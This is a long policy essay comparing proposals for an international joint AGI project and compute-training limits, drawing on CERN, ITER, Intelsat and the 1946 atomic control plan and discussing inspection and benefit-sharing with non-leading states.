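An "Airbus for AGI" makes sense for governments that expect the race to continue, but it would add another developer that has to agree to a slowdown. Forethought suggests that American allies could threaten to build one if Washington refused a joint project, so the plan could still lead to a monopoly indirectly. But the threat works only if the allies might carry it out, and if they did, there could be an extra developer and no agreement.

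| | MAGIC | Brundage's project | Intelsat for AGI | Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the models | Its own scientists | Companies that gradually pool their work | Companies under contract | A partnership of mid-sized economies |
| Limit on training elsewhere | 10^24 FLOP | None at first | 10^27 FLOP without approval | None |
| Pace | Each step waits for proof of safety | Security and safety first, then faster | Faster at first, with pauses at critical points | Fast enough to reach the frontier |

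### Choices inside the project

Hiring companies under contract is quicker than absorbing them, because the staff, software and management stay together and governments do not have to buy out the shareholders. But the contractor would know far more about the models than the officials supervising it, and if the contract paid for more capable models, the contractor would have a strong incentive to play down risks. If two contractors were competing for the next contract, they could end up racing each other within the project. A single organisation with its own staff would avoid this, but merging the leading companies would be much harder than setting up a new institution. Their chief executives are rivals, and Brundage suspects that even close cooperation would need an exemption from competition law.

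Companies may be more willing to join if the alternative is worse, and Brundage thinks some would prefer joining to heavy regulation or nationalisation. The US government might not need to take them over. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines a project run by the US government alone and suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim the necessary computing power. This would effectively ban frontier training elsewhere in the country, although lawyers disagree about whether the act allows it.

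A single site is easier to guard and inspect, but the host government could seize everything at once. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure. Location has been a problem even for the European version of CERN for AI. The computer scientist Holger Hoos wants a central facility as a "visible focal point", but a Commission source told Science|Business that EU states would struggle to agree on where to put it.

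Distributing the data centres, as Forethought proposes, would reduce the host's power, but training a single model across distant sites is slow. The largest runs would probably still take place at one site, and with half the computing power in the United States, that site would often be American. The founders could avoid this by putting the largest clusters elsewhere, but that would make the United States less likely to join.

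The founders must also decide how many of them it takes to stop a training run. Suppose each of nine founders has a 30% chance of recognising a dangerous run and a 5% chance of mistaking a safe one for dangerous. If they judge independently, the two rules below give very different results.

| Who can stop a run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one founder | 96% | 37% |
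| Any five founders | 10% | Almost none |

These numbers are invented, but they support letting any founder stop a run, as long as a mistaken stop does little harm. But Brundage warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint project and catch up. A good compromise would let any founder stop a run for a week or two and require agreement from several founders to extend the stop.

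Staff also need the power to stop a training run, because governments would often be slow to notice a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to call an emergency pause, and that a board of technical experts approve every new model in advance. Developers would have to make the case that the next stage is safe before starting it. They would also report test results at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and after each set increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

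In 2025, OpenAI's policy required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. During a training run that used ten times the effective compute of the last one, OpenAI's rule would require three rounds of tests and the other two only one each. A joint project that makes unusually large jumps in compute should test at every doubling.

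Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC vet all research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states, because a safety method can also help someone build a stronger model. If MAGIC learned to get the same ability from a smaller and more understandable model, someone else could apply the technique to the largest models and make them much more capable. They cite the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose secret from the public from 1942 to 1946 despite employing about 130,000 people at its peak. But the project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered. Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy.

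Brundage would make the project more open, because outsiders may mistake a secretive project for an attempt to win the race and because secrecy keeps out useful criticism. To limit leaks, each group of staff would know only some of the project's methods. The project could reasonably publish its test results, safety plans and accident reports while withholding anything that makes training more efficient, but its scientists would often disagree about whether a particular result should be published.

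All of the plans let owners keep their existing models. Forethought's treaty restricts only new training, and Hausenloy and colleagues would leave narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, alone. This avoids disruption for customers and makes the plans easier for companies to accept. But companies could use their current models to look for better algorithms, so a monopoly on training also needs rules for that research, at least when it uses the strongest models.

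### Whether a monopoly would slow development

The argument that a monopoly would slow development has three premises: a sole developer has nobody to race, it can therefore pause without falling behind, and it will choose to pause when the next step looks dangerous.

Whether the project has rivals depends more on the ban than on who owns the project. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, relies on a global limit on computing power to keep the consortium out of a race. If China stays outside, the project still has a rival. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not accept that. Brundage would like China involved fairly early but admits he has no solution to the rivalry between the two countries. A member could also race in secret, and it would have more to gain than before because the other members would have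 stopped.

If a rival does remain outside, the project can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, which is why Forethought wants such large training runs. Suppose the rival's largest run would have matched the frontier had the project not existed, the rival quadruples its computing every year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. The rival's effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, so a project with a *k*-fold lead can pause for ln *k* / ln 12 years before the rival catches up.

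| Size of the project's run compared with the rival's | Possible pause if the rival's computing quadruples yearly | Possible pause if chip controls freeze the rival's computing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 1 year |
| 10 times | 11 months | 2 years and 1 month |

These pauses do not delay the technology, however. If the rival keeps growing, a run 10 times larger produces the more capable system about 11 months sooner than anyone would otherwise have built it. The project can then wait 11 months, during which it alone has the system and can study it, but the rival still reaches the same level when it would have anyway. Forethought accepts that its plan would speed up development at first, but considers this worthwhile if the project can stop and start development later. It argues that even a few months' pause at a critical point could be hugely valuable.

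That is a reasonable bet if scientists can study a powerful system without losing control of it and would learn much more about safety from it than from its weaker predecessors, but a bad one if the system is dangerous as soon as it exists. Chip controls would improve the bet by lengthening the pause and delaying the rival too. But governments that could control chips that tightly would have less need for the larger runs.

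If the ban covered every country and everyone obeyed it, the project could pause for any length of time, but its members might not want to. Under Forethought's proposal, members would share the profits in proportion to their investment, so a long pause would cost them money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That looks high beside the blueprint's figure of $6.6 billion for 2028, but even at $100 billion, finance ministers would ask when they would see a return.

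Forethought's rules also seem to make it easier to start a training run than to release the resulting model. Deployment needs a two-thirds majority, but starting a run is not on the draft treaty's list of major decisions. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could apparently order one by itself, provided it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The other founders could use their shut-off switches, but cutting off a run that the United States had ordered would be a serious diplomatic step. MAGIC's rule is better for a slowdown because the project must stop unless its scientists can show that the next step is safe.

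Even MAGIC's rule assumes that the scientists could recognise a safe system. MIRI holds that no company, government or coalition could yet build superintelligence safely. That view is compatible with a later joint project, which Scher and colleagues allow for at the end of their halt. It is also compatible with a joint laboratory that studies existing models during the halt and trains nothing larger, as MAGIC might do in its early years.

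### Why a monopoly needs inspectors

A joint project can monitor its own chips, but it cannot see how members use theirs. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on cloud companies to enforce the ban, because these companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. That should catch a customer who breaks the rules, but not a government that orders its own cloud companies to help it cheat. The plan leaves such cases to "mutual verification" between members, which in practice means some kind of inspectorate.

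The size of the problem depends on the limit. The Oxford blueprint counts AI clusters equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States and 231,000 in China in October 2025, though it probably misses many clusters. Suppose a government diverted various numbers of chips to a secret training run and ran them at half their maximum speed.

| Diverted chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (MAGIC's limit) | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP (Forethought's limit) |
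|---|---|---|
| 5% of the Chinese total | 2 days | 5.5 years |
| All of the Chinese total | 2.4 hours | 100 days |
| All of the American total | 31 minutes | 3 weeks |

A government could break MAGIC's limit over a weekend using too few chips for anyone to notice. To break Forethought's limit within a few months, it would have to divert so many chips that customers and foreign intelligence agencies would notice. The higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it allows far more powerful models outside the project. The higher limit would also become harder to enforce over time. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, in four years the 5% could take less than a month to train a model as capable as one from a 10^27 run today.

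The project would also find it hard to pause without inspectors. Brundage writes that outsiders' abilities limit how long the project can slow down, and that the project may only be able to guess what those abilities are. A cautious director who did not know whether a secret rival existed would have to plan as if one did, and might keep going when a pause mattered most. The project could pause if inspectors were able to say with some confidence that nobody else was training a frontier model.

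### Which institution to ask for first

Some advocates of binding limits on AI think that campaigning for a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that governments might realistically fund a new laboratory, but that it would spend years catching up with the companies. They think a version that improved safety would require a pause and a merger of the leading companies, and they do not expect company bosses or governments to accept that. They want governments to agree now on which kinds of AI to forbid and create an inspectorate next, as many earlier treaties set limits before working out in detail how to enforce them. Their argument assumes that safety depends more on enforcement and political will than on further research.

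Haydn Belfield proposes building both a joint project and an inspectorate. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of his plan, the joint project would train the frontier models and then share them with the world under the inspectorate's supervision. Countries would have a reason to accept inspection because it would give them access to the models as well as to chips. Inspectors would protect the project's monopoly by preventing other countries from building up enough computing power to challenge it.

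A monopoly would also simplify the inspectors' work. Slow cables between chips hamper both approved and forbidden training runs, which is a serious flaw if dozens of licensed companies train models in ordinary data centres. If all approved frontier training takes place at the project's own sites, inspectors can fit slow cables in all other data centres, whose customers can still use finished models. Only the project's sites would need the more intrusive checks on what the chips are doing.

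The critics are still right that the inspectorate should come first, because it can enforce a halt without a joint project and the project would need it to maintain a monopoly. Governments that began with the project could spend years negotiating over sites, shares and contracts while companies continued frontier development. Securing data centres against foreign states and having companies test each other's models, both parts of Brundage's plan, need not wait because neither requires a ban. Funding for larger training runs should wait until inspectors can check that other countries have stopped.

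## What CERN, Intelsat and the 1946 atomic plan show about joint projects

Supporters of a joint AI project often cite earlier joint projects between governments. To judge how much we can learn from each one, it helps to ask whether it had a monopoly, whether it made something of military or commercial value, whether its members included rivals, and who controlled it. Governments built CERN, the satellite consortium Intelsat and the fusion project ITER. They never built the atomic authority that the United States proposed in 1946, which would have been the closest precedent for an AI project with a monopoly.

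### CERN and ITER

Each of CERN's 25 member states has one vote on its council, regardless of how much it pays. Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget and Bulgaria well under 1%. Contributions are based on national income, averaged over recent years, and no member has to pay more than a quarter of the total. With this formula, members don't have to bargain over their shares every year.

Equal votes are easy to accept at CERN because there is little to gain from controlling it. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, so physicists in non-member states can read the same papers as those in Germany. The World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN, did have enormous commercial value, but CERN gave the software away in 1993. A joint AI project with a monopoly couldn't do the same with its model weights.

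CERN also has no monopoly. The American laboratory Fermilab competed with it for decades and discovered the top quark in 1995, and nobody had to stop Fermilab from building accelerators. Even so, CERN's members argued bitterly in the late 1960s over where to put a larger accelerator. Several countries offered sites, and Britain withdrew from the project in 1968. The dispute ended only when the project's director, John Adams, proposed building the machine next to the existing laboratory, and Britain rejoined. Choosing a site for the world's only frontier AI project would probably cause even more conflict. CERN is a good model for a laboratory that does open safety research, but it offers little guidance on how states could share power over a dangerous technology.

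The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Some of them are rivals, and Russia stayed in after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But fusion power is still far from the market. The members contribute mostly components rather than money, so that their own companies learn to make them. Europe and South Korea both make sections of the same steel vessel, and six members made superconducting wire for the largest magnets. In 2006 the members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to start operating in 2016. By 2024 the cost had reached roughly €20 billion, and ITER's managers proposed adding another €5 billion and starting research in 2034. Some of this delay was probably unavoidable, because nobody had built such a machine before. But dividing up the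 manufacturing made it worse, and in 2022 engineers had to plan repairs to vessel sections whose edges didn't match well enough to weld. An AI project that let each member supply its share of the chips and software could have similar problems, and a rival still racing outside the project could then overtake it.

### Intelsat's American majority

Intelsat is the closest example of a commercial monopoly that the United States led and other countries chose to join. Congress passed a law in 1962 to create Comsat, a privately owned company that would set up a global satellite system with other countries. According to COMSAT (1978), the company was formed in February 1963 and Intelsat had eleven original members. The United States started with a large lead in satellite technology. Intelsat bought its satellites from American manufacturers such as Hughes and TRW. Pelton (2025), who saw early Soviet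 communications satellites in a Russian museum, describes them as heavy, clunky and significantly behind the American ones. Other countries could buy into the American-led system or wait years for their own.

In their 1964 agreement, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the founders aimed to create a single global system. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the costs, which the founders estimated at $200 million, and held the same percentage of the satellites and the votes. Comsat had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. States that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion to make room. New members alone could therefore never reduce Comsat's share below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Comsat also managed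 the system from day to day.

Comsat could win an ordinary vote by itself. But fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, the type of satellite and large contracts, required votes in favour to exceed Comsat's own by at least 12.5 percentage points. The original shares were as follows.

| Members | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0% |
| Western Europe, 15 members | 30.5% |
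| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% |

Nothing major could pass without Comsat, because the others had only 39% between them. A major decision also needed 12.5 points beyond Comsat's 61, so Western Europe could block one if it stayed united, since Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points. There was an exception for decisions needed to get the first satellites into service. If members were still deadlocked after sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had, so Europe could delay the first satellites for two months but not stop them. Britain's 8.4% would just miss the lower requirement, and the negotiators had probably worked out these numbers.

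That rule made sense for an organisation that wanted to launch quickly. In a slowdown, it would let a disputed training run go ahead. A joint AI project that copied Intelsat's weighted votes would therefore need to block disputed training runs by default, as in the safety protocol that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose.

Intelsat's purchasing rules are more worth copying. According to the UK Foreign Office text, contracts went to whoever offered the best equipment at the best price. Members divided the work in proportion to their shares only when bids were comparable. Every member could use jointly funded inventions in the satellite system without charge. Awarding contracts this way avoided ITER's problem of many countries making parts of the same machine, but it also gave American companies most of the early work. European governments resented this because they were paying nearly a third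 of the cost.

Intelsat's other members accepted the American majority partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement required the members to report on permanent arrangements by 1969. The permanent agreement, which opened for signature in 1971, tied each member's investment to its use of the system and capped any member's votes on the board at 40%. It also gave some powers to an assembly in which every state had one vote, and Intelsat's own staff gradually took over management from Comsat. As other countries made more international calls, the American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s. A leading country can therefore agree to give up control of a project it started, at least when its security does not depend on keeping it.

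### How Intelsat's monopoly ended

Intelsat's legal protection against competitors was weak. Under the 1971 agreement, a member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first. Intelsat would assess whether the new system would do it "significant economic harm", but could only make a recommendation.

American rockets gave Intelsat stronger protection. France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, in the early 1970s and needed the United States to launch it. Washington agreed on condition that they did not use it commercially, and Symphonie went up in December 1974. The episode strengthened France's case for a European rocket, and the first Ariane flew five years later. If a group of countries used chip controls to protect an AI monopoly, the controls might similarly work well for a few years while giving the excluded countries a strong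 reason to make their own chips.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat at first. Votes roughly followed international telephone traffic, and the Soviet Union had so little of it that joining would have given it a tiny share of a system run by an American company. In 1971 it and its allies signed an agreement to create their own organisation, Intersputnik, in which each state had one vote. China joined Intelsat in 1977 and the Soviet Union joined in 1991, shortly before it broke up. Intelsat could wait for them to join because a second satellite network did no harm to anyone outside the telephone business. A joint AI project could not wait in the same way, since a second frontier developer would restart the race.

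The United States eventually broke Intelsat's monopoly. In 1984 Ronald Reagan decided that competing satellite systems were in the national interest, and the American company PanAmSat launched one in 1988. New undersea cables also took much of the telephone traffic. A US law of 2000 put pressure on Intelsat to privatise, which it did the following year. The monopoly had lasted for as long as Intelsat's most powerful member wanted it, and a joint AI project would be in the same position unless the other members controlled something the United States could not easily replace, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips.

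Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Forethought also calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a multinational project in a commercially and strategically important technology. That is fair with regard to ownership, since Intelsat shows that countries will buy minority stakes in an American-led venture and that the leader's share can fall without the venture collapsing. But the American military had its own satellites, and nobody worried that Intelsat's next satellite might cause a catastrophe. Intelsat never had to hold back a technology its members wanted, which would be the main job of an AI monopoly during a slowdown.

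### Why the 1946 planners distrusted inspection

In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. They first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

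The main difficulty was that atomic power and atomic bombs require much of the same work. A country could openly run a plant for power, and an inspector would have to work out whether it also intended to make weapons. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single uranium-separation plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and track where scientists worked, which the host country would resent.

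The consultants also doubted that a police force could keep up with the science. An inspector can't look for a factory that uses a method he has never heard of, and the best scientists would not want to spend their careers checking other people's accounts. Even honest governments would suspect each other of cheating, which would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

The 1946 plan called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the dangerous plants, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors, and run power reactors whose fuel was hard to turn into a bomb. The authority's scientists would do much of the inspecting as part of their ordinary work.

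The 1946 atomic plan would have made violations easier to prove by giving an international authority the sole right to mine uranium. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine was for. Under the plan, any mine the authority didn't run would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The same reasoning supports a monopoly on frontier AI, because inspectors could treat a large training run outside the joint project as a violation without having to judge whether the model was dangerous.

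A complete halt has this advantage too, but the consultants didn't consider one because they wanted the benefits of atomic development. Their argument is therefore a reason to prefer a monopoly to a system of licensed companies. It does not show that a joint project has to come before an inspectorate. It does expose a weakness in plans that leave large data centres with their present owners, because chips used to serve customers can also train models, much as a power plant can also make bomb material. If governments took the 1946 reasoning literally, the joint project would have to own every large AI data centre, including those that only run finished models.

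The consultants who wrote the 1946 atomic plan knew it depended on the fact that only uranium could start the release of atomic energy on a useful scale. They wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron would do. Advanced chips are similarly scarce now, but fewer are needed for the same result as algorithms improve. The consultants also relied on "denaturing", mixing fuel with other isotopes so that it could run a reactor but not a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this was not technically possible in the way people then believed. That is clearest for plutonium, since diluted uranium at least has to be enriched again. An AI project that let outsiders use "safe" versions of its models would similarly rely on a technical barrier that might not last.

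The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. Its guards could not stop a host government from seizing a plant, but other countries would not fall behind because they would have similar plants on their own soil. Forethought's plan to distribute data centres partly follows the same logic. This balance protects members from each other but does not preserve a slowdown. Once one government has seized its data centres, the others have strong reason to seize theirs, and all of them would resume the race with better models than before.

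Later experience suggests the consultants were too gloomy about inspection. The IAEA's whole inspectorate is about as large as the one they expected a single plant to need, and among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty only North Korea has cheated and built a bomb. But most of the countries the IAEA inspects had already decided they didn't want a bomb. The consultants were worried about rivals who wanted one, and an AI inspectorate would face two rivals who both want to lead.

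### Baruch's changes and the Soviet objections

Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had toughened the consultants' plan, which, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He would also have left more of the mining to private companies.

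The Soviet Union objected most strongly to the order of the steps. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources first, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Even the consultants' version set no date for the United States to stop making them. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. The survey could also have revealed targets for American bombers.

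American officials had reason to go slowly, because Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. But the order of the steps also let Washington learn Soviet secrets and then leave, having given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. A UN committee would oversee compliance, but the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have given up its advantage before it knew whether the controls worked.

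Much of the argument was about the veto. Moscow did not trust a United Nations in which American allies had most of the votes, and a Soviet adviser, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, expected the United States to run any controlling body in practice. Baruch insisted on removing the veto. Several American critics, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the veto hardly mattered, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other countries could threaten that without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, so he had little room to compromise.

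Both objections would return in negotiations between the United States and China. The order of steps should be easier to agree on this time, since both countries could register their chips in the same week and stop their largest training runs on the same day. A survey would also reveal fewer secrets than in 1946, because the largest data centres are hard to hide. The veto may be just as hard to settle, but negotiators could avoid Baruch's mistake of making it a public test of strength.

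### Whether the offer was serious

In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt" at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe are more sceptical. They think the consultants believed in their plan, but that by mid-1946 the US government had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. They say much the same of the Soviet side. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

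The consultants produced a serious design, but Baruch turned it into an offer that the Soviet Union was almost bound to refuse. A fairer offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, because any of several causes would have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union were in conflict over Europe and Iran. Many American officials saw the bomb as their best defence against a larger Soviet army and expected to keep their lead for years. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's survival.

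The failure of the 1946 atomic plan is poor evidence against the idea of a monopoly. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, since the UN commission closed in 1952 and the weaker IAEA followed in 1957. That may well be true, but Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors, so he would probably have rejected a body that only carried out inspections too. By the time governments created the IAEA, both sides had the bomb and neither had to give it up to join.

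Zaidi and Dafoe list changes in circumstances that might have made agreement possible. One is equal strength in both nuclear and conventional weapons, which would have made it easier to find a bargain that required equal sacrifices. The United States and China are closer to equal strength in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, when only the Americans had the bomb. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues guess, a freeze would require both countries to give up something similar, which is probably the best reason to expect a different result.

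Other differences make AI harder to govern. Private companies build most of it, and it was already a major economic technology when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021. In 1946, governments controlled atomic energy and nobody yet depended on it. Additional nuclear weapons also become less useful once a country can retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious point of diminishing returns, so a government that is slightly behind may always fear falling further behind. The negotiators of 1946 had also seen what happened to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the 1946 plan is only one case, and that a single large shock could have changed its outcome.

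Governments have never combined a monopoly, military value and rival members in a working institution. The 1946 plan would have been the first.

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat | 1946 atomic plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it have a monopoly? | No | No, other fusion projects continue | Largely, on international satellite calls outside the Soviet bloc, until the 1980s | Yes, on all dangerous atomic work |
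| Military or commercial value? | Little of either | Possible commercial value, decades away | High commercial value | High military value, with hopes of cheap power |
| Were rivals members? | Few, and they shared only open science | Yes, including the United States, China and Russia | China from 1977, the Soviet Union only in 1991 | It needed the Soviet Union, which refused |
| Who controlled it? | Members, with one vote each | Seven members, who make most of the parts themselves | An American company at first, then members according to use | An authority under the United Nations, with no veto in Baruch's version |
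| What happened? | It still works | Its cost rose about fourfold and it is some 18 years late | It worked, then the United States let in competitors | Governments never created it |

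## Offering benefits that bring other states in

A few states would run the inspectorate or the joint project, but nearly all the others would have to follow its rules. Most of these other states have no frontier company to slow down, so a limit on training would restrict them and offer little in return. Benefit-sharing is meant to give them a reason to join.

### What non-leading states would give up

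Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, every member has to register its chips, move small clusters into monitored sites, admit inspectors and forbid large training runs. Peru would give up very little today by joining, but India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia would give up more because they hope to build their own AI industries. A halt would also preserve the current ranking of countries in AI, since American and Chinese companies could keep their best models while nobody else could train one as good.

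Non-leading states would lose some independence too. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that countries could come to rely on foreign models for growth and public services. The supplier could then threaten to cut them off unless they adopted the policies it wanted.

The body needs some states' consent more than others'. Chip suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan matter most, because they could equip a rival project. States that could host hidden data centres matter too, and if the training limit is low, that means nearly every state. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 1,600 hidden H100s would be enough to cheat quickly, and they need only about two megawatts, which almost any country's grid can supply. Under Forethought's limit of 10^27, a cheater would need about 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts,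 which far fewer countries could supply without anyone noticing.

States with capable spies and hackers, such as Russia and North Korea, could steal model weights and continue training from there. Forethought wants these states in particular to benefit from the arrangement, so that they have less reason to steal. But if the body allocated benefits according to how much harm each state could do, it would reward states for becoming more dangerous. A public formula that treats all states alike, except for chip suppliers, which would get separate deals, would avoid this.

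Two groups already compete for these states. The United States launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to secure the supply chains that AI depends on. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign, and the European Commission has since joined on behalf of the EU, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. China's rival group is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the 29 states that signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* also includes Malaysia, where foreign companies have built many data centres.

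The number of signatories later rose to 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29. So the American group has most of the chip suppliers, while the Chinese one has several possible hosts and at least two states with experienced hackers, Russia and Iran. If the United States and China founded the body together, each could recruit from its own group, but if the United States founded it without China, it would have to offer many of the hosts more than Beijing does.

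### What the body could offer

Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the proceeds. Forethought adds security guarantees, and states could also ask for a say in decisions. Some of these benefits would not survive a halt, and the provider could take some of them back.

| Benefit | Would it survive a halt? | Could the provider take it back? |
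|---|---|---|
| Use of existing models | Yes | Yes, if they run on the provider's servers, but not if states have copies |
| Computing time | Yes, for running models and small training runs | Yes, if the chips are in the provider's data centres |
| Help with adoption | Yes | Not after the cables are laid and the staff have their training |
| Money | Yes, if it comes from aid budgets or current revenue | Only future payments |
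| Ownership shares | In part, since much of their value depends on future models | It depends on who holds them and which courts protect them |
| Security guarantees | Yes | Yes, possibly when a state needs them most |
| A say in decisions | Yes | Only by changing or ignoring the treaty |

Access to existing models is the quickest benefit to provide, and price is a barrier to it. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. But Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that benefit-sharing is redundant because AI spreads anyway. Anyone can download good models for free, and Xi Jinping presents China's open models as a global public good, according to Business Standard's *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*. The body can't use a model as an incentive if every state already has a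 copy, so it would have to offer the stronger models that companies keep on their own servers.

A halt would make computing time easier to give away, because companies could no longer use their chips for large training runs. Five per cent of the Oxford blueprint's total for American chips would be about 54,000 H100s, which could run models for hospitals, schools and farmers in countries that have no large data centres.

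Many people could not yet use these benefits because they lack internet access. About a third of the world's population has no reliable connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting immediately with digital infrastructure and narrow tools for health, farming and public services. These help people whether or not frontier AI development continues, and they are hard to misuse.

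The offers so far are small. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, each would get seven or eight places a year. Xi also promised to set up AI cooperation centres with six regional and political groups and to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, less than two cents per person in low- and middle-income countries.

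Some governments want much more. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official called for all countries to have affordable access to AI infrastructure, computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. WAICO's stated aims include making AI safe and fair, but they don't include limiting how much AI training anyone may do. If WAICO provided what Iran wants, a slowdown body would compete with an organisation that offered similar benefits and asked for less in return.

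Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on AI or clean water, but it is also the hardest to get from rich countries. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries gave more than the UN's target of 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Ownership shares look easier to obtain, because the owners give up part of a future profit instead of a sum in this year's budget.

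### What a share of the profits would be worth

Forethought's plan for a joint project includes the most precise offer to non-members. A non-member is "in good standing" if it verifiably does no training above 10^27 FLOP without permission and does not attack members, including by cyberattack. It can then buy cheap but restricted access to the project's models and can trade in AI products. Members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty and to give it a fair share of any resources that AI makes valuable. A non-member that loses its good standing is cut off from all AI-related trade.

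The project also reserves 10% of its equity for states in good standing. It divides half of this equally among them and half by population. Suppose 180 states with 7.5 billion people qualify, which is roughly the whole world without the nine founders. A state of 50 million people then holds

5% ÷ 180 + 5% × (50 million ÷ 7.5 billion) = 0.028% + 0.033% = 0.061%.

If the project distributes $100 billion in profit, this state receives about $61 million, or $1.20 per person. The half that is split equally among states heavily favours small ones.

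| Population | From the equal half | From the population half | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $28 million | $0.7 million | $28 million | $28 |
| 50 million | $28 million | $33 million | $61 million | $1.20 |
| 250 million | $28 million | $167 million | $194 million | $0.78 |
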